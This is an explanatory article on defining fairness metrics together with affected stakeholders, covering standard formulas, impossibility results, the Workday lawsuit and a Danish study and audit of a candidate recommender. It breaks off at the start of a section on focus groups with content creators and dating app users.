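# Co-designing fairness definitions with the people affected: interviews, workshops and their limits

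## Fairness metrics and the case for asking those affected

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies whether systems that score, rank or select people treat them fairly. Its main tools are fairness metrics, formulas that measure how equally a system treats groups or individuals. Experts wrote nearly all of these formulas, often drawing their idea of fairness from moral philosophy or anti-discrimination law. In recent years, some researchers have instead asked affected stakeholders what they consider fair and tried to turn the answers into metrics. Affected stakeholders are people whose chances or treatment depend on a system's decisions, such as job seekers and loan applicants. The work counts as co-design when participants help create the definition or metric as well as comment on it.

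### One applicant's complaint

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a company whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 positions with companies that use Workday's screening, and that every application failed (United States District Court, Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Four other plaintiffs over forty give similar accounts, and each reports at least one automated rejection email for a job whose requirements they say they met. No court has yet found these allegations true.

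A hundred rejections of one man do not, on their own, give a value for any fairness metric. The court took the critical issue to be whether Workday's recommendations have a disparate impact on applicants over forty, meaning that they disadvantage that group more, regardless of intent. Measuring this requires comparing the success of older and younger applicants, and therefore knowing which applicants were older. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's filings from November 2026, reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age at all, because the data the plaintiffs obtained before trial contain no ages. The judge will hear the matter in March 2027.

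Another formula might compare only applicants who could have done the job, but nobody knows how well rejected applicants would have performed. If people object to being rejected by a machine without being given a reason, no comparison of success rates will reveal that, however good the data.

### Eight formal criteria

A fairness criterion is a condition precise enough to check. It consists of a metric, the groups or people to compare, and a threshold, which is the largest departure from equality that still counts as fair. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) explained eight metrics to people with no background in AI, and their notation covers all eight. Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision, such as a recommendation for interview, and Ŷ = 0 means an unfavourable one. Y = 1 means that the person truly merits the favourable decision. G = 0 means that the person belongs to a protected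 group, such as applicants over forty, and G = 1 means that they do not. The vertical bar in a probability means "among". Each group metric is a difference between two rates, so zero means exact equality.

Demographic parity holds when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = 0

Demographic parity uses only decisions and group memberships. It is therefore easy to compute when group membership is recorded, but it does not account for qualifications.

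Conditional statistical parity brings qualifications back in. Among people who share chosen legitimate features L, such as credit history in a loan decision, every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = 1) = 0

The result depends heavily on the choice of L. If an employer counts a recent degree as legitimate, the metric compares only older and younger applicants who have recent degrees, so it doesn't measure any disadvantage caused by the degree requirement itself.

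Equal opportunity holds when, among those who truly merit the favourable decision, every group receives it at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = 0

Predictive equality is the same condition for the people who do not merit it. Every group's undeserving members slip through at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 1) = 0

Equalized odds holds when equal opportunity and predictive equality both hold. Its metric is the larger of the two gaps:

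max(equal opportunity gap, predictive equality gap) = 0

The outcome test turns the question round and starts from the people whom the system selected. Among them, the same share of every group should truly merit the decision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 0) − P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 1) = 0

If the selected members of one group turn out better than everyone else, the suspicion is that they had to clear a higher bar.

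Equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalized odds and the outcome test all need Y, which is seldom the plain truth. In credit data, Y is a good or bad label that somebody recorded. In hiring, it may be only a past recruiter's decision. If that recruiter was biased against older applicants, a system could reproduce the bias exactly and still score perfectly on equal opportunity.

The remaining two criteria concern individuals. Consistency is high when similar people receive similar decisions:

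1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

Here ŷᵢ is the decision for person i, n is the number of people, and the inner sum runs over the k people most like person i. Luo and colleagues set k at five. If a system rejects an applicant (0) but accepts four of the five nearest neighbours (an average of 0.8), that applicant adds 0.8 to the outer sum. A score of 1 means that everybody got the same decision as their neighbours. However, a system that rejected all older applicants could still score very well if the measure of similarity includes years since graduation, because older applicants would mostly be one another's neighbours.

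Counterfactual fairness holds when a person's decision would be the same had their protected attribute been different. As a metric it is the share of people for whom this is so:

(1/N) Σ 1{ p(X, A) = p(X, A′) }

N is the number of people, p is the system's decision, X is the rest of the person's record, A is the actual attribute and A′ is the altered one. The bracket equals 1 when the two decisions agree and 0 when they do not. In this version the researchers change only the attribute. Kusner and colleagues, who proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), also required a causal model to work out how the rest of the record would have differed. Software can easily pass the simpler version for the wrong reason, because it gets a perfect score if it never receives an applicant's age, even if a graduation date in the same record reveals the age.

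### Groups, individuals and procedures

Group fairness means that some rate is equal between groups, and all the criteria from demographic parity to the outcome test are of this kind. Individual fairness means treating people alike when they are alike in the relevant respects. A lender can satisfy either one without the other. A bank could lend to men and women at identical rates but choose the women by lot, which satisfies demographic parity but is unfair to every creditworthy woman who isn't picked. It could also treat all similar applicants alike and still turn down most of one group, because that group's members share some trait that counts against them.

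Group rates can also hide poor treatment of people who belong to two groups at once. A system might treat women well on average, and applicants over forty well on average, but treat women over forty badly. Researchers therefore apply the group formulas to combinations of attributes, and Luo and colleagues then report the largest gap between any two subgroups. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and some soon contain very few people. Individual fairness avoids this problem but requires somebody to define similarity, and there is no neutral way to do so.

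All eight metrics concern outcomes. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, for example which information it uses. Psychologists of organizational justice had long distinguished the two in workplaces. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that no standard metrics of procedural fairness exist. The few concrete efforts mostly check whether a model uses features such as race or gender, or remove those features from it. They leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by a fair procedure, such as whether anyone read the application, whether the applicant could correct a mistake, and whether a rejection came with a reason.

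### Ninety places for two hundred applicants

A small example shows how much the choice of metric matters. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 60 in A and 30 in B are qualified. There are 90 places. Suppose the selector knows exactly who is qualified and always takes qualified people first.

| Places for A and B | Selection rate, A and B | Qualified applicants who get a place, A and B | Qualified share of those selected, A and B |
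|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 | 60% and 30% | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| 45 and 45 | 45% and 45% | 75% and 100% | 100% and 67% |
| 50 and 40 | 50% and 40% | 83% and 100% | 100% and 75% |

Selecting all the qualified applicants satisfies equal opportunity, predictive equality and the outcome test. It fails demographic parity, because A's members are twice as likely to get in. Selecting 45 people from each group satisfies demographic parity, but then only 75% of A's qualified applicants get a place, compared with 100% of B's. This second selection rejects fifteen qualified applicants from A and admits fifteen unqualified applicants from B.

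Equal opportunity is not obviously the right criterion here, because the example stipulates who is qualified. In practice, someone has to write a test to decide that, and B's thirty may reflect worse schools or a test that measures familiarity with A's habits. Someone who believes this will see the 60 and 30 split as the injustice and think equal opportunity certifies it. Someone who thinks the selector must take applicants as they come will side with A's fifteen. They disagree about what the difference between 60 and 30 means, and none of the listed formulas is relevant to that question.

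The split of 50 and 40 is a compromise that allows selection rates to differ within a threshold. B's selection rate is exactly 0.8 of A's, and 0.8 is the best-known threshold for demographic parity. Luo and colleagues describe it as the standard of US law, but it comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact in hiring. With this tolerance, ten of A's qualified applicants are rejected, instead of fifteen under equal selection rates.

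No selector is perfect, and errors make the conflict worse. Without the limit of 90 places, a selector that accepted 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups would satisfy equalized odds. It would select 48 qualified and 8 unqualified people from A, and 24 qualified and 14 unqualified people from B. Demographic parity would fail because the selection rates would be 56% for A and 38% for B. The outcome test would also fail, because 86% of those selected from A would be qualified but only 63% of those selected from B.

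This is an instance of a general result. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), derived it from an identity that ties the error rates of any yes-or-no predictor together:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that merits the favourable decision, and v is the share of those selected who merit it. If an imperfect predictor has the same v and the same true positive rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them must differ. An imperfect predictor therefore cannot satisfy both equalized odds and the outcome test unless the base rates are equal.

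Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a companion result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted a given score to mean the same probability in every group, truly positive members to have the same average score in every group, and the same to hold for truly negative members. A risk score can meet all three conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction.

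The impossibility results show that mathematics alone cannot settle which fairness metric to use, so somebody has to choose. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) observe in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that the choice often falls to AI researchers and evaluators, who currently make it ad hoc. The results do not show that affected stakeholders should make it instead, but they leave open who should.

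### Where co-design comes from, and two reasons for it

Co-design comes from participatory design, which began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist, worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union to study how computers would affect its members' jobs. The project helped bring about agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems, as well as their own representatives to deal with those systems. In the 1980s, the UTOPIA project involved workers in design itself. Researchers and members of the Nordic graphic workers' unions used simple mock-ups to try out tools for newspaper page make-up before the software existed.

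That work combined two arguments. The first was that typographers knew things about making up a page that no programmer knew. The second was that people have a right to a say in changes to their own working lives, whether or not they have special knowledge. Fairness researchers have adopted the methods and the first argument, but they mention the second much less.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo and colleagues give three reasons for involving the people whom a system judges, all concerning knowledge: fairness has too many meanings for a single metric, existing metrics miss nuances, and lay people's notions of fairness often diverge from experts' practice. Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024), who designed metrics with content creators and dating app users in *Recommend Me?*, also start from a concern about knowledge. They argue that a fairness metric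 is meant to capture how fairly a system treats its users, but that the metric's designers rarely involve those users. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) also warn against the "formalism trap", the attempt to account for fairness by mathematics alone.

The Workday case shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of the argument from knowledge. Applicants know which requirements they met, what the rejection said and what a year of rejections did to them, and little of that is in the vendor's database. But they cannot see inside the software. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday contends that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on any of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had switched on none. This is one party's argument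 in a live dispute, but if it is right, applicants may be unable to tell whether an algorithm or a recruiter rejected them. Their testimony would then be poor evidence of what caused the rejections, though still good evidence of what matters to them.

The argument that people have a right to a say does not depend on any of this, just as voters need not be experts on taxation to vote on it. But most fairness studies fall well short of what that right requires. A researcher who only wants people's knowledge may interview a few well-placed people, learn what they can, and overrule them where they are mistaken. If people have a right to a say, it also matters whom the participants represent and whether their answer binds anybody. Nygaard worked with a union, which answered to its members and had the power to bargain. A dozen people who answered a post on social media have no members to answer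 to and no bargaining power. An operator that listens to them and then deploys whatever metric it likes has satisfied at most the argument from knowledge.

The people affected include employers who receive a poor shortlist and the recruiters who draw it up, as well as job seekers. Kaya and Bogers interviewed all three groups but insisted that the harms are not alike, since job seekers risk discrimination and the loss of work. Including more perspectives adds knowledge, but when authority is being shared out, it matters a great deal whether job seekers have one voice among several or the deciding one.

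### How researchers ask

Researchers use the term "elicitation" for any procedure that draws out what people consider fair. The most common is the semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer covers a fixed list of topics but can follow up on any answer. The fixed list lets researchers compare interviews, and the freedom to follow up leaves room for unexpected answers. Kaya and Bogers held interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. They began by asking each person what fairness in hiring meant to them, and gave their own definition only afterwards to avoid steering the answer.

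Smith and colleagues chose focus groups, in which several people discuss the topics together, because they wanted to uncover tensions between participants and get beyond what each could think of alone. After pilots, they settled on three or four people per group. Participants first wrote down their ideas in a shared document and then discussed them. Kaya and Bogers also considered focus groups but chose interviews, because they could not get enough people into one place at one time and thought people might talk more comfortably about being treated unfairly without a group listening. Both choices are reasonable, but they affect what participants reveal and learn. People are more likely to share a painful or embarrassing experience in an interview, but an interview doesn't let them discover from another participant that a rule they favour would harm that person.

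A workshop is a session in which participants work on a task and produce something, such as a ranking of metrics or a draft definition. Workshops and focus groups can overlap. The focus groups that Smith and colleagues ran produced written metrics, so they were effectively workshops. Some studies combine formats. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues first met each participant individually to explain the metrics and ask for preferences, then brought participants together in teams to negotiate a common choice.

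Interviews and workshops produce hours of talk, which researchers usually reduce by thematic analysis. A researcher goes through the transcripts and attaches a short label, called a code, to each passage of interest, using the same code for similar passages. The codes go into a codebook, with a description and sample quotations for each, and the researchers then group them into broader themes. In the *EARN Fairness* codebook, for example, the remark "I think there is some space", about how strict a credit model should be, appears under "Some Room for Unfairness". In the studies by Smith and colleagues and by Kaya and Bogers, the first author did the initial coding and co-authors then discussed it until they agreed. Such agreement guards against one person's eccentric reading, but not against a reading that all the authors share and the participants would reject.

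### Goal, definition, metric, threshold

Turning discussion into a working criterion usually takes four steps, and Smith and colleagues had their participants attempt all of them. People first set a goal, which is what should improve. They then define in a sentence what fairness would mean. Next, they choose a metric by specifying the data to collect, the groups to compare and the calculation to use. Finally, they set a threshold for when the result is fair enough.

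For a complaint like that of the plaintiffs over forty, the goal might be that older applicants are not shut out. One definition would be that older and younger applicants with the same skills are equally likely to get a favourable grade from the software. Workday's skills-matching tool reports grades such as "strong", "good", "fair" and "low", so a possible metric is conditional statistical parity, with the skills in the job posting as the legitimate features and "strong" or "good" as the favourable decision. The threshold might be a gap of five percentage points.

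Part of the complaint is lost at each step. "Shut out" could equally have led to a definition about interviews or jobs instead of grades. Treating skills as the legitimate features assumes that the job posting listed the right skills. The definition omits the automated email entirely. A single definition may also have several metrics, each with its own parameters and thresholds, according to *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022), a paper on recommender systems. If the software returns a ranked list, for example, the metric may also have to account for each candidate's position. Whether the final number still measures what the complaint was about is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure.

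Thresholds get the least discussion of the four, though they can change whether a result counts as fair. Luo and colleagues note that no universal standard exists for them. In the example of the 200 applicants, the split of 50 and 40 places just passes the 0.8 rule, but its gap of ten percentage points is twice what a five-point tolerance would allow.

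## Hiring in Denmark: forty interviews about a candidate recommender

Jobindex runs Denmark's largest job portal and also sells recruiting services to employers. For each open position, its recruiters search a database of CVs, draw up a shortlist and encourage the people on it to apply. In 2023 the company added a candidate recommender, software that shows recruiters a list of suggested CVs before they start their own search. Kaya and Bogers interviewed forty people about what would make such a list fair, then matched their answers to existing fairness metrics.

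### How the recommender works

The database held over 160,000 CVs at the time of the study. The recommender uses the text of a job posting and a CV to predict a score for how well they match. It puts the highest-scoring CVs at the top of the recruiter's screen. Recruiters can use the list, add to it from their own searches or ignore it.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a later audit of the same system, adds that Jobindex trained the model on candidates' replies to earlier job suggestions. The company does not know whom employers finally hire. Equal opportunity and other metrics that depend on knowing who truly merited the decision are therefore very hard to use here, whatever the interviewees might have thought of them.

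Four groups have a stake in the list. Recruiters receive it, and job seekers appear on it. Employers never see it, but the shortlist drawn from it affects them. The agency owns the system and has its own commercial interests, which may not match those of the other groups.

### Who took part

The researchers interviewed 10 recruiters, 16 other agency employees, 9 job seekers and 5 representatives of employers. The other employees mostly worked in sales, human resources and job advertising.

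To find job seekers, the researchers sent a short survey to a panel of people who had agreed to let the agency contact them. Of the 246 who replied, 30.1% said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, 50% said they had not, and 19.9% did not know. The 74 people who said yes then rated how far they blamed each of six characteristics. They blamed age most often by far, followed by gender. These figures show which grievances the researchers could follow up, but they are not estimates of how common discrimination is in Denmark, since people with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey.

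Anyone who answered could volunteer for an interview, and nine people did, seven men and two women. Three were in their sixties, and five came from outside Denmark. Kaya and Bogers concede that the group should have been more diverse in gender and ethnicity. Employers were even harder to recruit, because most had no time or no interest. The five who agreed ranged from a non-profit with 12 staff to a public educational body with 700.

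The researchers chose interviews over focus groups partly for practical reasons and partly for privacy. In a mixed group, a job seeker might have had to describe being discriminated against in front of recruiters who could later handle their CV.

### The interview, step by step

After introductions, the interviewer asked what fairness in hiring meant to the person. Most people first mentioned qualifications. One recruiter said that anybody with the right qualifications should hear about a job, "no matter where you're from or what your age or your gender is", and several colleagues and job seekers said much the same. People disagreed about what counted as a qualification. A sales manager wanted to include personality, and a key account manager cultural fit.

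Some answers had little to do with selection. Three of the nine job seekers talked about feedback from employers, and one of them wanted "a decent reject", a rejection that explains why. A recruiter thought it unfair to waste candidates' time on jobs for which no employer would interview them. Others asked for job advertisements clear enough for people to judge whether to apply. Two sales managers thought a small company should be able to reach the same candidates as a large one.

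The interviewer waited until then to offer the researchers' own definition, which they had adapted from an earlier study of software practitioners. It described fairness as a matter of whether recruiters or their tools perform differently for different groups, such as age, gender or racial groups, in ways people may consider undesirable.

The interviewers then presented hypothetical scenarios. In one, a recruiter is looking for an IT manager. The top results are all men, and qualified women and non-binary candidates appear only at the bottom. Job seekers heard two versions of this scenario with different characteristics, at least one of which they had mentioned in the survey. The other interviewees heard the IT scenario and a second one, in which a well-known company and an unknown start-up post similar jobs and the well-known company gets the more relevant candidates.

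Six people called lists like the IT one a problem, while five looked for an innocent explanation, such as the men being better qualified or the recruiter having typed in particular search terms. Many said that whether a list was a problem depended on the occupation, since men dominate some fields and women others. One participant said that if five of the 25 qualified people in the database are women, then one in five of those contacted should be a woman. No recruiter brought up whether they would notice a skewed list themselves.

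On the start-up scenario, a sales manager suspected that recruiters try harder for a big brand because it is a good customer. Two other employees thought the lists might differ for good reason, because small firms often want generalists and may use different job titles for the same work.

The interviewer then asked participants about their own experiences. Employees who dealt with customers had heard some customers say they did not want new graduates or people close to retirement. Some companies preferred not to see women who had small children or might soon take maternity leave. Job seekers described treatment they attributed to their age, gender, ethnicity or family life. Recruiters pointed to their own working conditions, such as being new and not knowing which keywords to search for, or missing good candidates in a busy month. Employers admitted they had hired people because they resembled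 the existing team.

The last main task was a brainstorm. The interviewer described a list of 20 qualified candidates from a recommender and asked how recruiters could judge its fairness if they could have any information they wanted about the people on it. For most participants, candidates had to be qualified before anything else mattered. Seven people, with at least one from each group, wanted to compare the list with the pool it came from. One recruiter said that 18 women on the list would be a problem if the pool was half men. Another admitted to getting distracted at around the twentieth CV, so a candidate's position on the list mattered too. Four job seekers asked for diversity, but only one person fully supported equal quotas. One job seeker also raised the size of the pool, saying that if only five people are qualified, the employer should interview all five.

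### Did people change their minds?

Kaya and Bogers report that people began with individual fairness, tied to qualifications, and shifted towards group fairness once they had to evaluate a list. The interviews they quote include examples of this shift. Two job seekers first said that only qualifications should count, but later wanted to check whether the list matched the make-up of the pool. Another job seeker and two employers' representatives first favoured equal treatment or equal chances, then wanted to make the same check.

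People may have changed their answers because they thought harder when they met a concrete case that their initial slogan about qualifications could not settle. If so, their later answers deserve more weight than their first ones.

But the interviewer had been talking about groups since the opening question. The supplied definition was about groups and named three kinds, and the IT scenario described a group missing from the top of a list. Job seekers had encountered the subject even earlier, because the survey asked those who felt aggrieved to consider age, gender, country of origin, ethnicity, skin colour and sexual orientation one by one. After half an hour of this, we would expect people to mention groups.

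The task pushed in the same direction, because anyone can count the women on a list of 20 names. The list alone isn't enough to check whether similar people are treated alike, which requires seeing who was left off and deciding who counts as similar.

The two ideas also probably conflict less than the word "shift" suggests. Kaya and Bogers merged the participants' first answers into a definition under which all qualified candidates have the same probability of being shown to recruiters, being contacted or applying, regardless of sensitive attributes. If every qualified woman and every qualified man has the same probability p of getting a place on a list, then on average a share p of each group will get one. Equal chances for individuals therefore imply equal average rates for groups, though groups can have equal rates even when individuals' chances differ. Nobody can tell one person's chance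 from a single list, so someone who believes in equal individual chances may well compare groups when checking a list, without having changed their mind.

The study's design cannot separate these explanations because all participants got the same prompts in nearly the same order. It would have helped to have half of them evaluate the list before hearing any definition or scenario, or judge one rejected candidate's complaint instead of a list.

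The prompts explain less about what people said once they were discussing groups. The supplied definition did not mention qualifications or proportions, and it was just as compatible with equal numbers of men and women, which almost nobody demanded. Several participants instead favoured proportionality to the qualified pool, and others defended the lopsided list outright. The interviews are therefore reasonable evidence that these people favoured proportionality over quotas when comparing groups, but much weaker evidence that they would have compared groups unprompted.

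### Conditional parity and skew

Kaya and Bogers matched the wish to compare the list with the pool to conditional demographic parity, with being qualified as the legitimate feature. Suppose that 100 people in the database are qualified for a job, 30 women and 70 men, and that a list of 20 contains 3 women. The selection rate is 3/30 = 10% for women and 17/70 = 24% for men, a gap of 14 percentage points. The women's rate is 0.41 times the men's, about half the minimum under the 0.8 rule.

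A proportional list would have six women. A list with five would fail the 0.8 rule, since 5/30 is only 0.78 of 15/70, so the rule is very strict for a single list. If Jobindex filled the 20 places by drawing qualified candidates at random, about 40% of the lists would have five women or fewer and fail. About 8% would have three or fewer. A list like the one in the example is therefore a reason to look at more lists, and several in a row would be strong evidence that something is wrong.

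Kaya and Bogers do not settle who counts as qualified, but they warn that women's training and work experience may differ from men's in a historically male-dominated society.

For the recruiters' point about position, they suggest skew, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi introduced in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), a paper on LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. Skew compares a group's share of the first k results with its desired share, which here is its share of the qualified pool:

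skew@k = ln(share of the first k results / share of the qualified pool)

Women make up 15% of the example list and 30% of the pool, so their skew is ln(0.15/0.30), or about −0.69. For men it is ln(0.85/0.70), or about +0.19. A skew of zero means proportional representation. The logarithm puts halving and doubling at equal distances from zero, so a group with twice its share of the pool would have a skew of about +0.69.

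With k set at 20, skew does not depend on the order of the list, because the value would be −0.69 whether the three women were at the top or the bottom. The order matters only when k is smaller. If all three women are among the first ten, skew@10 is ln(0.30/0.30) = 0, which is perfect. If all three are in the second ten, their share of the first ten is zero and the logarithm has no finite value. Somebody therefore has to decide how far down recruiters read. The LinkedIn paper suggests using the length of a results page, for instance 25, but adds that a measure covering the whole ranking may be preferable, and proposes one. The recruiter who got distracted at around CV number 20 provided a rough value of k for Jobindex.

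### Diversity, coverage and the Gini index

Kaya and Bogers translate the wish for diverse lists into category-based diversity, a family of metrics that treat a characteristic such as gender as a set of categories and measure how well a list mixes them, but they do not choose a formula. A list of ten women and ten men scores best on most of these metrics. In the example pool, that list would select 33% of the qualified women and 14% of the qualified men. Maximum diversity would therefore violate conditional demographic parity by a wide margin, this time against men, so an agency can't assume that the two metrics agree. Some participants also thought that the right mix depends on the team the person would join, which no metric computed on the list alone can reflect.

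Coverage is the share of available job seekers whom the system ever recommends:

coverage = number of different people recommended / number of people available

The link to the interviews is weak. Kaya and Bogers base it on one employee, a copywriter, who proposed measuring whether the agency gets more applicants overall and what can be said about them. The number of people who apply differs from the number the software recommends, and an agency could double its coverage by recommending people who don't want the jobs.

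Coverage is also crude, because a person whom the system recommends once counts as much as one whom it recommends every day. The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, makes up for this. It sorts people from the least to the most exposed and computes

Gini = Σⱼ (2j − n − 1) Eⱼ / (n Σⱼ Eⱼ)

where n is the number of people and Eⱼ is how often the system recommends the person in place j of that order. Zero means that everybody gets equal exposure. Take four job seekers who share eight recommendations. If two of them get four each and the others get none, coverage is 50% and the Gini index is 0.5. If the split is six and two, coverage is still 50%, but the Gini index rises to 0.625.

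Kaya and Bogers recommend the Gini index as a way to account for rank, but only the weighted version, Gini-w, does this. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023), which they cite for the index, distinguishes the two versions. The ordinary version counts every place on the list equally, so an agency that computed it would learn nothing about rank. Gini-w divides each appearance by log₂(rank + 1), so first place counts as 1 and twentieth place as about 0.23. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction.

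Coverage and both versions of the Gini index do not account for whether a person suits the job. Rampisela and colleagues explain that the measures they examine capture only how evenly a system spreads exposure, separately from relevance. To get a perfect Gini score over the whole database, Jobindex would have to recommend every electrician and every translator equally often, however many vacancies there were for each. That fits poorly with the one thing on which nearly all forty interviewees agreed, that qualifications come first. The metrics would make more sense within a pool of people qualified for similar jobs.

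### Company parity and what had no metric

For employers, Kaya and Bogers propose comparing the average number of candidates whom recruiters contact for companies of different sizes. If recruiters contact 22 people per job for large firms and 17 for small ones, the gap is five. But the sales manager worried that small firms get less effort, and the scenario was about how relevant the candidates are. A recruiter could achieve parity by contacting enough poorly chosen people for a start-up. Jobindex also sells different levels of service, and recruiters spend more time on the more expensive ones. Unless the comparison holds the level of service constant, it will partly measure what each company paid for.

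The mapping does not include the decent rejection that job seekers wanted, honest job advertisements or respect for candidates' time. Some of these would be easy to count. For example, an agency could report the share of unsuccessful applicants who received a reason, if employers gave it that information. But Kaya and Bogers were looking for metrics for lists of recommended candidates, and these complaints concern what happens before and after the list is made.

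They also state that they did not use the lived experiences directly to select metrics. The drawback is clearest in the stories about customers who don't want mothers of small children. A recruiter who follows such a wish may still contact plenty of women, so a comparison of men and women could show no disparity. Detecting the harm would require comparing women with and without young children, and nobody proposed that metric.

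### An agency studying its own system

Twenty-six of the forty interviewees, or 65%, worked for Jobindex, so when Kaya and Bogers write that a majority of participants held some view, that majority may not have included any job seekers. Department managers and team leaders named many of the employees to interview, and sales representatives suggested the companies. People chosen this way may be knowledgeable, but they are unlikely to be the agency's harshest critics.

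The first author, Mesut Kaya, created the codebook for the analysis and is affiliated with both Jobindex and the IT University of Copenhagen. The study was supported by the FairMatch project. The university's record of the project lists Jobindex as the lead partner and a contribution of about 1.2 million kroner from Innovation Fund Denmark, a public body. Jobindex says the project is meant to help both candidates who have trouble finding jobs and companies that have trouble finding candidates. None of this suggests bad faith, and an outsider would probably never have had such access to recruiters. But a junior recruiter talking to a colleague about bias in the company's tools, or a job seeker talking to the agency that holds their CV, has reasons to be polite. Kaya and Bogers do not list this among the study's limitations.

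The sample's imbalance seems to have affected some conclusions more than others. Of the seven people the study names as wanting to compare the list with the pool, three were job seekers, two represented employers and two worked for the agency, so the case for conditional demographic parity does not rest on the agency's staff. Four of the nine job seekers raised diversity, which might have been the leading demand if job seekers had been the majority. The study gives no rule for weighing one group's wishes against another's, so the size of each group in the sample partly determines how much its wishes count.

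### The audit that followed

The 2025 study did not compute its metrics on real recommendations. The 2026 audit did so for one of them, conditional demographic parity by gender, over 27 months and 58,765 jobs. This metric divides the rate at which women reached each stage by the rate for men, so 1 means parity and a lower value means women reached that stage at a lower rate than men.

| Candidates counted | Recruiter skipped the recommendations | Recommender alone | Recruiter checked the recommendations |
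|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the recommended list | – | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Viewed | 0.69 | – | 0.73 |
| Clicked | 0.69 | – | 0.78 |
| Contacted | 0.81 | – | 0.85 |

If Jobindex had contacted the people at the top of each recommended list, women would have been 70% as likely as men to be contacted. The figure was 81% when recruiters worked without the recommendations and 85% when they looked at the recommendations first. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned from recruiters' habits in the years when they could still see candidates' names and photographs. They conclude that people and software together produce the fairest lists.

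The last conclusion is shakier than the rest because recruiters chose which jobs to handle with the recommendations. Those jobs may have been different from the start. In the table, the recommender's own lists were slightly more equal for the jobs where recruiters checked them (0.71) than for all jobs together (0.70), and the software had produced those lists before any recruiter looked. This difference is small, but the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 is small too.

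A more basic problem is that the "conditional" metric is not conditional on qualifications in the main figures. The interviewees wanted to compare qualified women with qualified men, but the figures compare all women with all men whose CVs were online that month, which is ordinary demographic parity. If a database contains 100 male electricians and 100 female nurses, and recruiters contact ten people for each of eight electrician jobs and two nursing jobs, men receive 80 contacts and women 20. The ratio is 0.25, although no recruiter preferred a man to a woman for any job.

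The audit partly addresses this by comparing the people contacted with the CVs in each of 87 job categories. Women did worse than men in about 85% of the categories. Their ratio was 0.59 among electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are from women. They did better than men among medical secretaries, at 2.43, and in executive management, at 1.39. The mix of vacancies therefore cannot explain the whole disadvantage. But not everyone in a category is qualified for a particular job, and Kaya and Bogers leave a comparison with qualified candidates to future work.

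The audit also measured gender, although age was the most common grievance in the job seekers' survey. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender or age in September 2021, to keep recruiters from taking them into account. The audit inferred gender from first names with high accuracy, but first names are a much poorer guide to age. Kaya and Bogers name age and ethnicity as subjects for later studies, and no figure for age has been published yet.

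### When the EU AI Act will apply

Kaya and Bogers say that the European Union's AI Act prompted their study. The Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used to recruit and select people. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks CVs for recruiters who can still override it, much like the Jobindex recommender. The law firm McCann FitzGerald likewise warns employers in *Employment Spotlight*, its briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, that having a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification.

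These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Existing bans on discrimination in hiring apply in the meantime. Once the duties begin, providers of high-risk systems will need practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric, so providers will still have to choose one.

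The amended law also helps with missing data. It lets providers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The Act applies to systems already in service when its duties begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Jobindex has used its recommender since 2023, so the duties may never apply if the company leaves the design alone. A redesign in 2028 to make the recommendations fairer could bring the system under the Act.

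## Content creators and dating app users: focus groups that wrote their own metrics

Kaya and Bogers picked existing metrics for the Danish recommender to match what their interviewees had told them. Smith and colleagues instead ran four online focus groups in which six content creators and seven dating app users described unfair treatment and then each wrote at least one metric to detect it. All 13 took part as providers, meaning people whose posts or profiles a recommender system shows to others.

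### Ninety minutes from experience to metric

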